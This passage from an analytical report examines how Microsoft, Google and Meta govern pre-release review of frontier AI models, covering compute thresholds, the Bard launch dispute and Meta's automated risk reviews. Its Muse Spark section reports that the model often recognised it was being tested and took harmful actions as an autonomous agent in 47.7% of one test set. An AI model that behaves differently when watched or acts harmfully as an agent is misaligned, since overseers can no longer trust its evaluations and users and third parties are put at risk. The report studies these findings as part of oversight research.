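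The "Executive Officers" responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. Staff give them the test results and a recommendation for release. In the recommendation, staff must argue that the risk is medium or lower, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. The officers must also judge whether staff made an honest attempt to find out what the model can do.

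Microsoft does not name these officers or limit who their delegates may be, so a delegate could in principle be someone close to the product. The framework describes only a recommendation in favour of release and does not explain what happens if staff advise against it. If followed exactly, it would prevent the release of a model that remains at high risk, but the people who apply the ratings and the people who approve the launch all work for Microsoft. Internal auditors and the board oversee the process, and employees can report concerns anonymously.

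### When fine-tuning triggers a review

Two kinds of model need the leading-indicator assessment. The first is any model that falls under the frontier requirements of laws such as the EU AI Act or its counterparts in California and New York. The second is any finished model, Microsoft's own or a partner's, that Microsoft has fine-tuned, or trained further, using more than a third of the computing power that went into the base model. If Microsoft doesn't know that figure for a partner's frontier model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

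| Base model's training compute (operations) | Fine-tuning that triggers assessment (operations) |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁴ | More than 10²⁴ |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁵ |
| Unknown, partner's model | More than about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

Suppose a team fine-tunes a partner's model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the rule, the team needs an assessment if the base model's compute is unknown. If the partner then reveals that it used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold rises to 10²⁵ and this requirement no longer applies, even though the model has not changed.

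Relative thresholds also allow more fine-tuning compute for large base models, which are the most likely to be dangerous. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computing power than pretraining, and a modest amount can be enough to remove a model's safeguards or teach it a new skill. The framework does not specify whether successive rounds count together. Four rounds that each used a quarter of the base model's compute would together match the original training run, but none would pass the threshold alone.

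Other rules cover some of these cases. A model already within the framework gets the six-month check, and a model that has had a deeper assessment needs another if significant fine-tuning might affect a tracked danger. But a partner's model that Microsoft has never assessed may have no earlier rating to update.

### MAI-Thinking-1's route

The Superintelligence team began working on safety during training. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* explains that the team penalised the model both for helping with harmful requests and for refusing harmless ones, with larger penalties for more serious potential harm. This training used the same system that taught the model to reason and write code. It is sensible engineering, but it is not independent review because the model's builders did it themselves.

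Microsoft says the developers identified harmful content, risks from agents and misuse for cyberattacks as the main dangers. The company first gave the model to selected customers in a private preview, then tested it more widely and opened the public preview in August. Microsoft AI says it also attacked the model continuously to find weaknesses.

Microsoft has published less about the frontier check. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, a short document for customers, refers readers to the technical paper for safety results. Its section on acceptable use is blank, and it contains no rating for any of the five dangers. The 2026 transparency report does not mention a leading-indicator assessment of the model, although Microsoft promises in its framework to publish a model's risk classification.

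This may be because the model was too small to need one. IntuitionLabs, a technology website, says the model was trained on 30 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, so pretraining would have taken about 6 × (35 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and applies its strictest rules, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

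This estimate leaves out post-training, which can take a lot of compute for reasoning models. If post-training used another 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, almost 60% as much as pretraining, the total would reach the EU's threshold. Because the model is this close, Microsoft should state whether it crosses the threshold.

If the model's training compute falls below the threshold, the framework may not have required a frontier check. Yet Microsoft AI describes the model as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of benchmarks. A legal threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, but it can exclude a capable model that was trained efficiently. Microsoft tied its framework more closely to these thresholds in February 2026. It later said the whole revision had involved no "shifts in operational policy". That is hard to reconcile with the change log, which lists a new scope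 and a new schedule for repeat assessments.

### Where a model could still slip through

The tool chooses requirements based on a team's answers, so a wrong answer can give a project the wrong requirements. For example, an engineer might honestly describe a feature as a simple chatbot because its ability to run commands is still experimental. If 2% of 2,500 cases a year went wrong in this way, 50 would get the wrong requirements. Microsoft has added quality control to catch such errors but does not report how many it finds.

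A wrong answer would let a model skip review. Even if everyone answered correctly, a new kind of danger could be missed if the questions didn't cover it. Microsoft set up its Emerging Technologies programme in 2025 partly for this reason. Its staff study new capabilities, such as long-term memory and control of a computer, and advise teams before formal rules exist. This should help, though teams can ignore advice more easily than a requirement.

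Models below the frontier go through a lighter review, which makes sense for most of them, since putting every small translation model through a weapons assessment would waste a lot of effort. But size is a poor guide to the harm an agent can do. Fara-7B is far smaller than a frontier model and can still operate a computer, so its safety depends mainly on the Standard's rules for agents.

Small models can get serious scrutiny. The central Red Team tested every model in the small Phi family that Microsoft released in 2024. The team and the developers found that a Phi-4 model that accepts speech guessed sensitive facts about speakers, such as their country of origin, in 27% of test prompts. A standing instruction not to do so reduced this to 0.4%. Microsoft can keep such an instruction in place in its own products, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without the instruction.

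The framework is less clear about employees' use of an unreleased frontier model. It requires a check "prior to deployment" but doesn't define deployment, so a model could spend months in internal use before anyone decides that deployment has begun. The earlier checks should at least give Microsoft some warning of what the model can do. Microsoft applies the Responsible AI Standard to AI applications that its staff use, and describes a gradual internal rollout of GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. But Copilot is a finished product, and an experimental model with access to company systems poses a different problem.

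Neither annual report describes a technical lock that keeps a model offline until someone records an approval. Microsoft has a central tool for the paperwork and, since 2024, a dashboard that tracks which teams have completed it. These help managers find unfinished reviews, but a team could presumably still launch a model without completing the paperwork.

### Partners' models and the missing joint board

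The framework mainly covers models that Microsoft develops. Microsoft does not appear to require its own frontier assessment when it puts an OpenAI model into Copilot without much fine-tuning. Instead, it relies largely on OpenAI's assessment of the model and its own review of the product. Microsoft still tests these models. In 2024, its AI Red Team examined every flagship model it added to the Azure OpenAI Service. For Copilot's voice feature, testers attacked GPT-4o with and without Microsoft's safeguards.

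In its 2023 paper for the British government, Microsoft gave the joint Deployment Safety Board a central place in the review of OpenAI's frontier models. The main text of the 2025 transparency report does not mention the board, even in a chapter on "deployment safety", which covers Microsoft's own process. The revised framework and the main text of the 2026 report do not mention it either. The companies may have closed the board, or it may still meet without Microsoft writing about it.

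These documents do not make clear who has the final say if Microsoft wants to launch an OpenAI model and OpenAI objects, as OpenAI reportedly did before the India test. Microsoft has since built a much more detailed process for its own staff, but it has not published a replacement for the joint one.

### The draft code of conduct

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which sets out how its own models should behave. THE Journal, an education technology magazine, summarised it in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if it can only finish by getting around the rules.

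The code could eventually make review easier. "Human control" is too vague to test, but a reviewer can tell an agent to stop halfway through a job and check whether it does. The draft does not specify who must run such a test or who may block a model that fails it.

Microsoft had not used the draft code in training at the time of publication, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft therefore did not shape MAI-Thinking-1, which was already in public preview. The model card attributes that model's design to "Humanist Superintelligence principles", an earlier name for a similar idea.

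## Google: two rival labs merged into one

Unlike Microsoft, which has added model lines over the years, Google has tried to get down to one. Until April 2023 it had two large AI labs, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, and each built its own language models. Google then merged them into Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. The merger ended much of the duplicated work, but Google has since faced complaints about rushed launches and late safety reports, problems that have little to do with how many labs it runs.

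### Two labs and two sets of models

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and gave it a high degree of independence for many years, according to TIME. DeepMind's leaders tried to secure more autonomy in 2021 and failed. Data Center Dynamics' *Google has merged its DeepMind subsidiary with Google Research's Brain division* describes DeepMind and Brain as rivals for attention and resources. DeepMind leaned towards long-term research, while Brain focused more on commercial uses.

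Both labs trained very large language models within a few months of each other. The last column of the table gives the estimated training compute, based on the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Lab | Published | Parameters (billion) | Training tokens (billion) | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 | 300 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
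| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 | 1,400 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Brain | April 2022 | 540 | 780 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

DeepMind built Chinchilla to show that models like Gopher were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Chinchilla used roughly the same computing power as Gopher and had a quarter of the parameters, but it did better on most tests. It was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. About a week after DeepMind published this result, Brain published PaLM, which was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter. By DeepMind's ratio, PaLM's computing power would have suited a model of about 145 billion parameters trained on 2.9 trillion tokens, which would also have been much cheaper to run. Brain had committed to PaLM's design long before then, and it is unclear when its researchers learned of DeepMind's finding. But a single lab would probably not have tried both approaches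 at full scale.

The labs shared some basic software, including JAX, a Google tool for training neural networks, but wrote separate code for their models on top of it. They also had separate chatbots, Brain's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow. Neither was in general public use when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The two labs also had separate review processes. DeepMind's own Institutional Review Committee assessed the lab's projects, papers and collaborations. Brain's work went through Google's company-wide review, which included a Responsible Innovation group that checked projects against Google's AI Principles and a council of senior executives that handled the hardest cases.

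### Why Google merged them

Google announced the merger on 20 April 2023. In *Google DeepMind*, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder who was to run the new lab, told employees that a single team backed by Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". In his own message, published by Google DeepMind (2023), Hassabis also wanted decision-making to be simpler. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist. His first job was to help lead work on a series of powerful models that could handle images as well as text, which became Gemini. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger more bluntly, as Google's latest attempt not to fall behind.

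Pichai also said the new lab would build AI "more safely and responsibly". Pooling researchers and chips could speed up the work, but the announcement does not explain how it would make the work safer. Google's responsible-AI researchers stayed in Google Research, a different division, so for the next year they worked outside the lab building Gemini.

The merger was also incomplete. A year later, some teams in Google Research were still building models, and Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that they would move to Google DeepMind too. He wanted to put the work that needed the most computing power in one place and give each product division a single access point for models. That could help reviewers a great deal, because the company could put a release gate at that point. Pichai presented the change as a way to simplify development and did not mention a release gate.

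### Bard and the edited risk assessment

The best-known dispute about review at Google came a month before the merger and concerned Bard, the chatbot that Google built on LaMDA to compete with ChatGPT.

Google had been cautious about chatbots. Three people said the company had judged Meena, a chatbot it announced in 2020, too risky to release, according to a *New York Times* report reprinted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. In December 2022 Google's leaders responded to ChatGPT by declaring a "code red", and Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, met the Advanced Technology Review Council, the executives who handled the hardest cases. He told them that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI and that they should fast-track AI projects.

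This account of the meeting relies partly on Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation group and was there. The *Times* reviewed a recording in which she recalled Walker saying "This is the company priority" and then "Let's get in line". She also said some executives had replied that they would maintain safety standards. Walker's words are quoted from her memory, not from a recording of the meeting.

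Gennai then told her group that it might have to compromise. Google scored products on several measures of readiness, and engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety. On fairness, she said, 80% or 85% might be enough for a launch. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation that appeared in Insurance Journal, reported her remarks. It drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Employees who tried Bard before launch complained that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash. In February one of them posted a message asking Google not to launch it, which nearly 7,000 people viewed.

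In March 2023, two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's release. Two people familiar with the process told the *Times* that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March and called it an experiment.

Gennai disputes much of this. She told the *Times* that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She said the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said it had kept the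 launch limited because of the internal debates, and that responsible AI remained a top priority.

A former high-level employee later made a similar allegation in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. The source is anonymous and could be one of the people who had already spoken to reporters, so the allegation adds little evidence.

Reviewers examined Bard and objected, but people with more authority overruled them and launched it. This does not look like a review bypass, because nobody has pointed to a rule that required the reviewers' approval. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside Google Cloud, except for research in sensitive areas such as biometrics or children.

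It is unclear who overruled the two reviewers who recommended stopping the launch. The senior leaders did if they knew about the recommendation, but if Gennai had already removed it, she overruled the reviewers and the leaders decided without knowing about the objection. Her replies do not settle this. She may well have both added risks to the document and deleted the recommendation, and her remark that reviewers were not supposed to make one suggests that she thought deleting it was proper. But a longer list of risks would not have told the leaders that the people who had studied Bard most closely thought it was not ready. Google could have avoided the problem by sending the leaders the reviewers' original document with Gennai's disagreements attached.

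### Where the reviewers went

Google broke up this arrangement within a year. WIRED reported in January 2024 that the company was splitting up the Responsible Innovation group. In April Pichai moved the responsible-AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building models. He said that other responsibility teams had recently joined Trust and Safety, a central group where Google was investing more in AI testing. He also said Google was standardising its launch requirements for AI features.

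The changes left Google with both embedded review, inside Google DeepMind, and central review, in Trust and Safety. Pichai said these changes would create clearer responsibility "at every level", but he did not say which group would prevail if the two disagreed about a model.

### Who decides under the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind has two review councils of its own. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks the lab's research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. In 2025 the council's chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led the lab's responsibility work. The AGI Safety Council, under the lab's co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from very powerful future systems.

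The councils' clearest power over a frontier model comes from the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind first published in May 2024 and revised for the second time in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protection. One is the ability to give substantial help to somebody planning a mass-casualty attack. Review then works as follows:

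1. Staff test models regularly and set an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level, to leave a margin for error.
2. If a model reaches an alert threshold, staff write a response plan, and a governance body must approve it.
3. If a model reaches the critical level itself, staff must also write a safety case, an argument that their safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. The model may not go out until a governance body accepts it.

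The September 2025 revision partly closed a coverage gap by extending the third step to large-scale internal deployment of models that are very good at AI research.

The framework is much vaguer about who decides. It lists the two councils and a Trust and Safety compliance council as examples of suitable bodies, joined by "and/or", so one council could approve a plan alone, or all three might have to. Unlike OpenAI's policy, the framework does not name an executive who makes the final decision. It also does not explain what happens if the councils disagree. Two of the three councils are independent of any single project team but belong to the lab that builds Gemini. Only the Trust and Safety council answers to Google as a whole.

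### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "release"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The company did not publish a model card summarising the safety tests.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google opens the model to the public as "experimental" |
| 2 April | A spokesperson says that a safety report and model cards are "forthcoming" |
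| 16 April | Google publishes a six-page card for the "preview" version |
| June | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| August | Sixty British lawmakers accuse Google of breaking its promises |

Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, list several promises Google had made. The company agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for all major public releases more powerful than the best existing models. It made similar commitments under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the launch one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement did not mention safety at all.

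Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He wrote on X that the results were probably missing because Google either had not finished its safety tests or had finished them and now withheld results until a model was available to all its users. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported his comments and Google's reply that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

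Google's own statements suggest that the delay was a failure of disclosure. They do not show that anybody bypassed internal review, though outsiders could not check. The company said it had tested the model before release, both during development and in separate "assurance evaluations". In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised one detailed technical report per model family, to follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. Gülen (2025) likewise reported in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage.

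The labels mattered because Google treated general availability as the release that required a full report. By then the public had been using the model for almost three months. People could use the preview through Google AI Studio, a website for developers, and Google was making the model widely available to American college students. The "preview" label usefully warns customers that a model may change or disappear, but it does not limit what someone could do by misusing the model.

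Google said it had already done the safety tests, so it could have published a short summary of the results for the version people were using. It could reasonably argue against a long report, because early versions change so fast that one would soon be out of date. But outsiders would have wanted to know in March that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, though not a critical level, as the June report recorded.

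The labels could have affected approval as well as disclosure. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, then in force, required an accepted safety case before "general availability". Read literally, this would have let the lab put a model that had reached a critical level into public preview, when the public first gets access, and get approval later. That did not happen with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was below those levels.

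In August 2025 the British lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when a model becomes publicly accessible. This definition would deal with the problem. They also asked for a set timetable for safety reports and the names of outside testers. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that Google said it was keeping its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside groups had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. In April the company had left the question about outside testing unanswered.

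Bankston raised another problem that a new definition would not solve. If Google reports once per model family, it may publish nothing on versions it later fine-tunes for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original.

### Gemini 3 and the pressure of 2026

Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, publishing a model card at launch and a separate report on dangerous capabilities at about the same time. It again offered developers the model as a preview, so a preview release need not delay safety documentation. By August 2026, Google had said it had begun training Gemini 4. The fair test for that model and later ones is the number of days between the first outside use and the publication of the safety results.

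The pressure to launch has not gone away. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised it for June, but was still testing it in August. Three engineers at the lab blamed the delays on the company's failure to make coding a priority, rather than on reviewers, and one described working 60-hour weeks to catch up. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve in coding.

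This is also a disadvantage of having one lab. The merger was meant to stop two teams from using scarce chips on the same problem, and Pichai says it helped accelerate Gemini. But when the merged lab misjudged the importance of coding, Google had no second large team that might have prioritised it. This supports Nelson's argument for parallel efforts, although the old rivalry between Brain and DeepMind was a wasteful way to get that protection.

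On 5 August 2026 Pichai put the lab under Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, who reports directly to him. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, while Hassabis became the lab's chair and gave up daily management. Kavukcuoglu therefore runs both the team that builds the model and the app team, which most wants to ship it. Some engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing its independence. Google replied that the lab would keep separate leadership and its autonomy in research.

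Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs in early September. Global affairs is closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work.

The move partly reverses Pichai's 2024 decision to put reviewers near the builders. In principle it could make the team more independent, because its members no longer answer to the head of the lab. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, a report by the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech, describes fears that the team will lose both independence and access to the lab's work. Lobbyists have their own reasons to dislike bad news about a new model. Reviewers outside the lab can test a model before launch only if its builders give them access in time, so the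 team will need a firm right to see every model before any outsider does, however Google labels it.

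## Meta: research, product and superintelligence groups

Meta has reorganised its model builders far more often than Google has. Since early 2023, the lead role in model development has moved from a research lab to a product group and then to a new superintelligence lab. In March 2026, Meta created another large group to improve that lab's models. Meta has also changed its review process. Under rules it published in April 2026, the executive who runs the superintelligence lab also approves the lab's models for release.

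### From research lab to product group

Meta's research lab, now called Fundamental AI Research or FAIR, is more than a decade old and has traditionally published its work openly. In May 2022 its researchers released OPT, a language model with 175 billion parameters. In February 2023 a different team, based mostly in Paris, released the first Llama, whose largest version had 65 billion. Press accounts from 2023 describe the two teams as competing for computing power, and several of Llama's creators soon left the company. Those accounts rely on unnamed insiders, so it is hard to judge how much damage the rivalry did. Meta did benefit from having two teams build language models, since it continued the Llama line and dropped OPT.

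That same February Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set up a generative AI product group, which took over Llama while FAIR kept to longer-term research. The arrangement worked well until Llama 4, which got a lukewarm reception in April 2025.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, gave his explanation in an interview, *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026). A lab normally has some people improving the current model and others exploring new approaches. Bosworth said Meta had put everything into Llama 3 and "unwittingly killed the pipeline", so when work on Llama 4 began, nobody had done the exploratory work on reasoning, or on designs that use only part of a model at a time. Bosworth is an executive describing his own company's failure, and an account that blames no one in particular is convenient for him. If he is right,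 Meta failed to coordinate its teams. It still had a large research lab, but apparently nobody was responsible for making sure the lab was preparing for the next Llama.

### The superintelligence lab

After Llama 4, Zuckerberg sought advice from Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, which prepares training data. According to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), Wang recommended a small team of exceptional researchers and a willingness to start from scratch. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, hired Wang as chief AI officer and put him in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta offered some researchers at rival companies pay packages worth more than $100 million.

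That August Meta split the new organisation into four groups, for research, superintelligence, products and infrastructure. *Mark Zuckerberg reshapes Meta's AI division amid superintelligence push* (Isaac and Tan, 2025) reported the split, citing people with knowledge of it, and a Meta spokeswoman declined to comment. FAIR continued as a research group. Wang's own team took over the frontier model and abandoned Behemoth, an unreleased model that had done badly in tests.

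The same sources described friction between the new hires and the old staff. Shengjia Zhao, who had come from OpenAI to be chief scientist, questioned Meta's existing researchers about their past work while interviewing them for new roles, and one person described a line outside his office. Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known AI scientist, left that November rather than report to Wang, according to NDTV's *New AI Venture Doesn't Scale Back Alexandr Wang's Role*. NDTV also relays a *New York Times* report of a dispute in which Wang wanted to concentrate on catching up with OpenAI and Google, while Bosworth and Chris Cox, another longtime executive, wanted to use Facebook and Instagram data to make products that people would use.

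In March 2026 Meta created an applied AI engineering group under Maher Saba, a vice president who reports to Bosworth, not Wang. According to The News International's *Meta builds applied AI organisation to improve model performance*, Saba wrote in a memo that the group would take existing models and "turn them into market-leading AI models" through post-training. Some reports took this as a demotion for Wang, which sources at Meta denied. He was still chief AI officer in October.

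Meta moved about 7,000 people into the applied group, with up to 50 employees for each manager. Some of those moved felt the company had drafted them. Bosworth later called the rollout "atrocious", and by September Meta was asking some of the group's engineers to become managers again, according to TechRadar's *Meta is begging some employees to step up and become managers again*.

Post-training can change what a model is able to do, so a post-trained model may need a new safety assessment. Two groups with different bosses now work on Meta's models, and a manager with 50 people has little time to notice when one of their changes calls for a new assessment.

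### How Meta automated its product reviews

In November 2023, Meta broke up its dedicated responsible-AI team and moved most of the members into the generative AI group. It said it would keep investing in safe development. Google made a similar move five months later. Meta's reorganisation put reviewers closer to the people building Llama, but it placed them in a group that Meta replaced less than two years later.

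Meta also had a much older system for reviewing changes to its apps. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, has overseen how the company handles personal data since 2012, and current and former employees say this made privacy reviews of products compulsory. Human assessors looked for risks such as privacy violations, harm to children and the spread of misinformation. Product teams could not release a change until the assessors approved it.

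In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, relied on internal documents and on current and former employees. They described the new process as follows:

1. The product team completes a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases an AI system gives an "instant decision", which lists the areas of risk and what the team must do about them.
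3. The team itself verifies that it has met those requirements, then launches.

Human review was no longer the default, but a project could still get one if it involved new risks or if the team wanted more feedback. Product teams would decide whether to ask for it. Microsoft also uses a questionnaire to select requirements, but says its responsible-AI experts review the work before release.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to put privacy first. Meta judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. Krieger said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive expected that more products would launch with less opposition and that this would cause more harm. A current employee close to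 the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible".

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. Its European headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and data in the EU. The company also said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec*. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automation could remove duplicated work, as long as people checked the results.

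The company's case is reasonable for a new button colour or a small change to a menu. However, the product team filling in the form now usually decides whether a change is low-risk, before anyone has examined it. Meta's documents also show that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people, which are not obviously low-risk.

Auditing a small random sample of decisions misses most of the mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system decides 9,000 cases a year and that careless answers make 1% of them look safer than they are. Then 90 risky changes launch without human review. Auditors who check a random 5% of the decisions will see about four or five of the 90, possibly after the changes have reached users.

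NPR's figure is about changes to apps, though people sometimes misread it as a claim about frontier models. Meta uses a separate process to review its most capable models for different dangers.

| | Product risk review | Frontier model review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | New features and changes to Meta's apps | Meta's most capable models |
| Main concerns | Privacy, young users, harmful content | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control |
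| How it begins | The product team fills in a questionnaire | Staff forecast what a planned model will be able to do, then test it during training |
| Who decides | Usually an automated system, after which the team checks its own compliance | The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk |

A new chatbot could need both reviews. Passing the frontier review would show that it is unlikely to help someone make a weapon, but the chatbot could still be unsuitable for a child.

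### The chatbot rules that passed review

In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's written rules for its chatbots, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", had allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The rules also let a chatbot write an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or make false claims about a living person if it added a disclaimer. Staff and contractors used the document, which was more than 200 pages long, when building and training Meta's AI products. Global News carried the investigation under the headline *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*.

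According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It removed the passages about romantic talk with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company should never have allowed such conversations. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent and said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had pointed out. In a letter to Meta, Senator Markey's office objected that the company had used the rules internally and had not revised them until the Reuters report made them public.

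The right departments reviewed the document and approved it despite its bad content, so this was not a case of bypass or a coverage gap. There is also no report that anyone objected and was overruled.

It is unclear how several departments could do this. Perhaps the lawyers looked only for legal exposure, the engineers checked only whether contractors could apply the rules, and each department assumed that another had considered children. Reviewers may also have skimmed the document because it was long. If Stone is right that the passages contradicted company policy, anyone comparing the document with the policy should have caught the problem, but a list of approvals cannot show whether anyone compared them. It would have been more useful to make one named person responsible for the rules on children and to have someone test the chatbots by posing as a child.

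### Who approves a frontier model

Meta published its first policy on extreme risks, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025. *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* divides the work into planning, evaluating a model while adding safeguards, and deciding. Findings at any stage "might prompt discussions" through a "centralized review process" that involves senior decision-makers. The word "might" makes this a weak trigger for review, because staff must judge whether a finding is serious enough to pass on.

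The replacement, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is more definite. Meta announced it on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and added loss of human control to the dangers that staff assess. Staff usually test a model before adding its safeguards, to find out the worst it could do. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk then rate its risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical. A high rating means that releasing the model could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe. Before releasing it, staff must add safeguards and show that these reduce the risk to moderate or lower. A critical rating can also stop further development.

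The document is inconsistent about who gives final approval for a release. One passage allows either the chief AI officer or the director to approve it, while another requires the chief AI officer's approval. The difference may be small in practice because the director works under the chief AI officer.

Meta still describes this as centralized review, even though Wang leads the people who build the models. Some checks are outside his lab. New launches across Meta must pass a separate risk review, an internal governance team periodically examines how the company manages risk, and the board oversees compliance. Employees may report breaches of the framework anonymously, but the reports go to the chief AI officer and the director as well as the governance team.

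Wang was also under heavy pressure to deliver, so Meta has given the decision to the executive who would find a delay hardest to accept. He told a podcast that late in 2025 Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, took him aside many times to warn that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Li told him, "this model has to work." She was talking about money, and there is no evidence that Wang approved anything unsafe as a result.

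### Muse Spark's review

Muse Spark, the superintelligence lab's first model, went through this process in the spring of 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives a far fuller account than Microsoft has published for MAI-Thinking-1. Before adding safeguards, staff rated the model high for chemical and biological risk because they could not rule out that it would substantially help someone make a weapon. They added refusals and monitoring for persistent misuse, then rated the risk moderate or lower. Wang and the director were the key decision-makers on the ratings. Staff from legal, policy, risk and compliance also took part, and the review ended with a sign-off. The lab's safety staff and Meta's AI security team wrote the report, so most of the testing was embedded review.

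Apollo Research, an outside group, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any model the group had previously examined. This is worrying because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Meta investigated and found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous abilities or affected the launch decision. Meta was right to publish the finding, which makes the model's good results on public behaviour tests less convincing.

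The release also depended on how Meta planned to use the model. In one set of tests, the model acted as an autonomous agent and took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Meta noted that these tests were not yet relevant because its assistant did not act autonomously. In July, however, Meta began offering Muse Spark 1.1 to developers, who could build agents with it. Meta evaluated the new version for that use.

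Smaller changes could go without a new assessment. Under the framework, a "non-material" modification keeps the old risk rating, even if it adds tools or increases a model's abilities in a dangerous area. It is difficult to decide whether a change is material without testing the modified model, and the applied group now has thousands of people working on improvements.

Meta handles limited trials better than Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly did in India. It gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small percentage of users before the full launch, but only after running preliminary assessments and switching on the chemical and biological safeguards. Meta's framework requires such an assessment when a trial version is reasonably likely to be more capable in the dangerous areas than versions users have already had. For an app with a billion users, even a 1% trial reaches ten million people.

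### Releasing the weights

Meta's choice between open and closed models affects how much testing a model needs. Anyone could download the Llama models. Wang's team discussed keeping its first model closed, which Isaac and Tan called a major departure for the company. Meta released Muse Spark only inside its own assistant.

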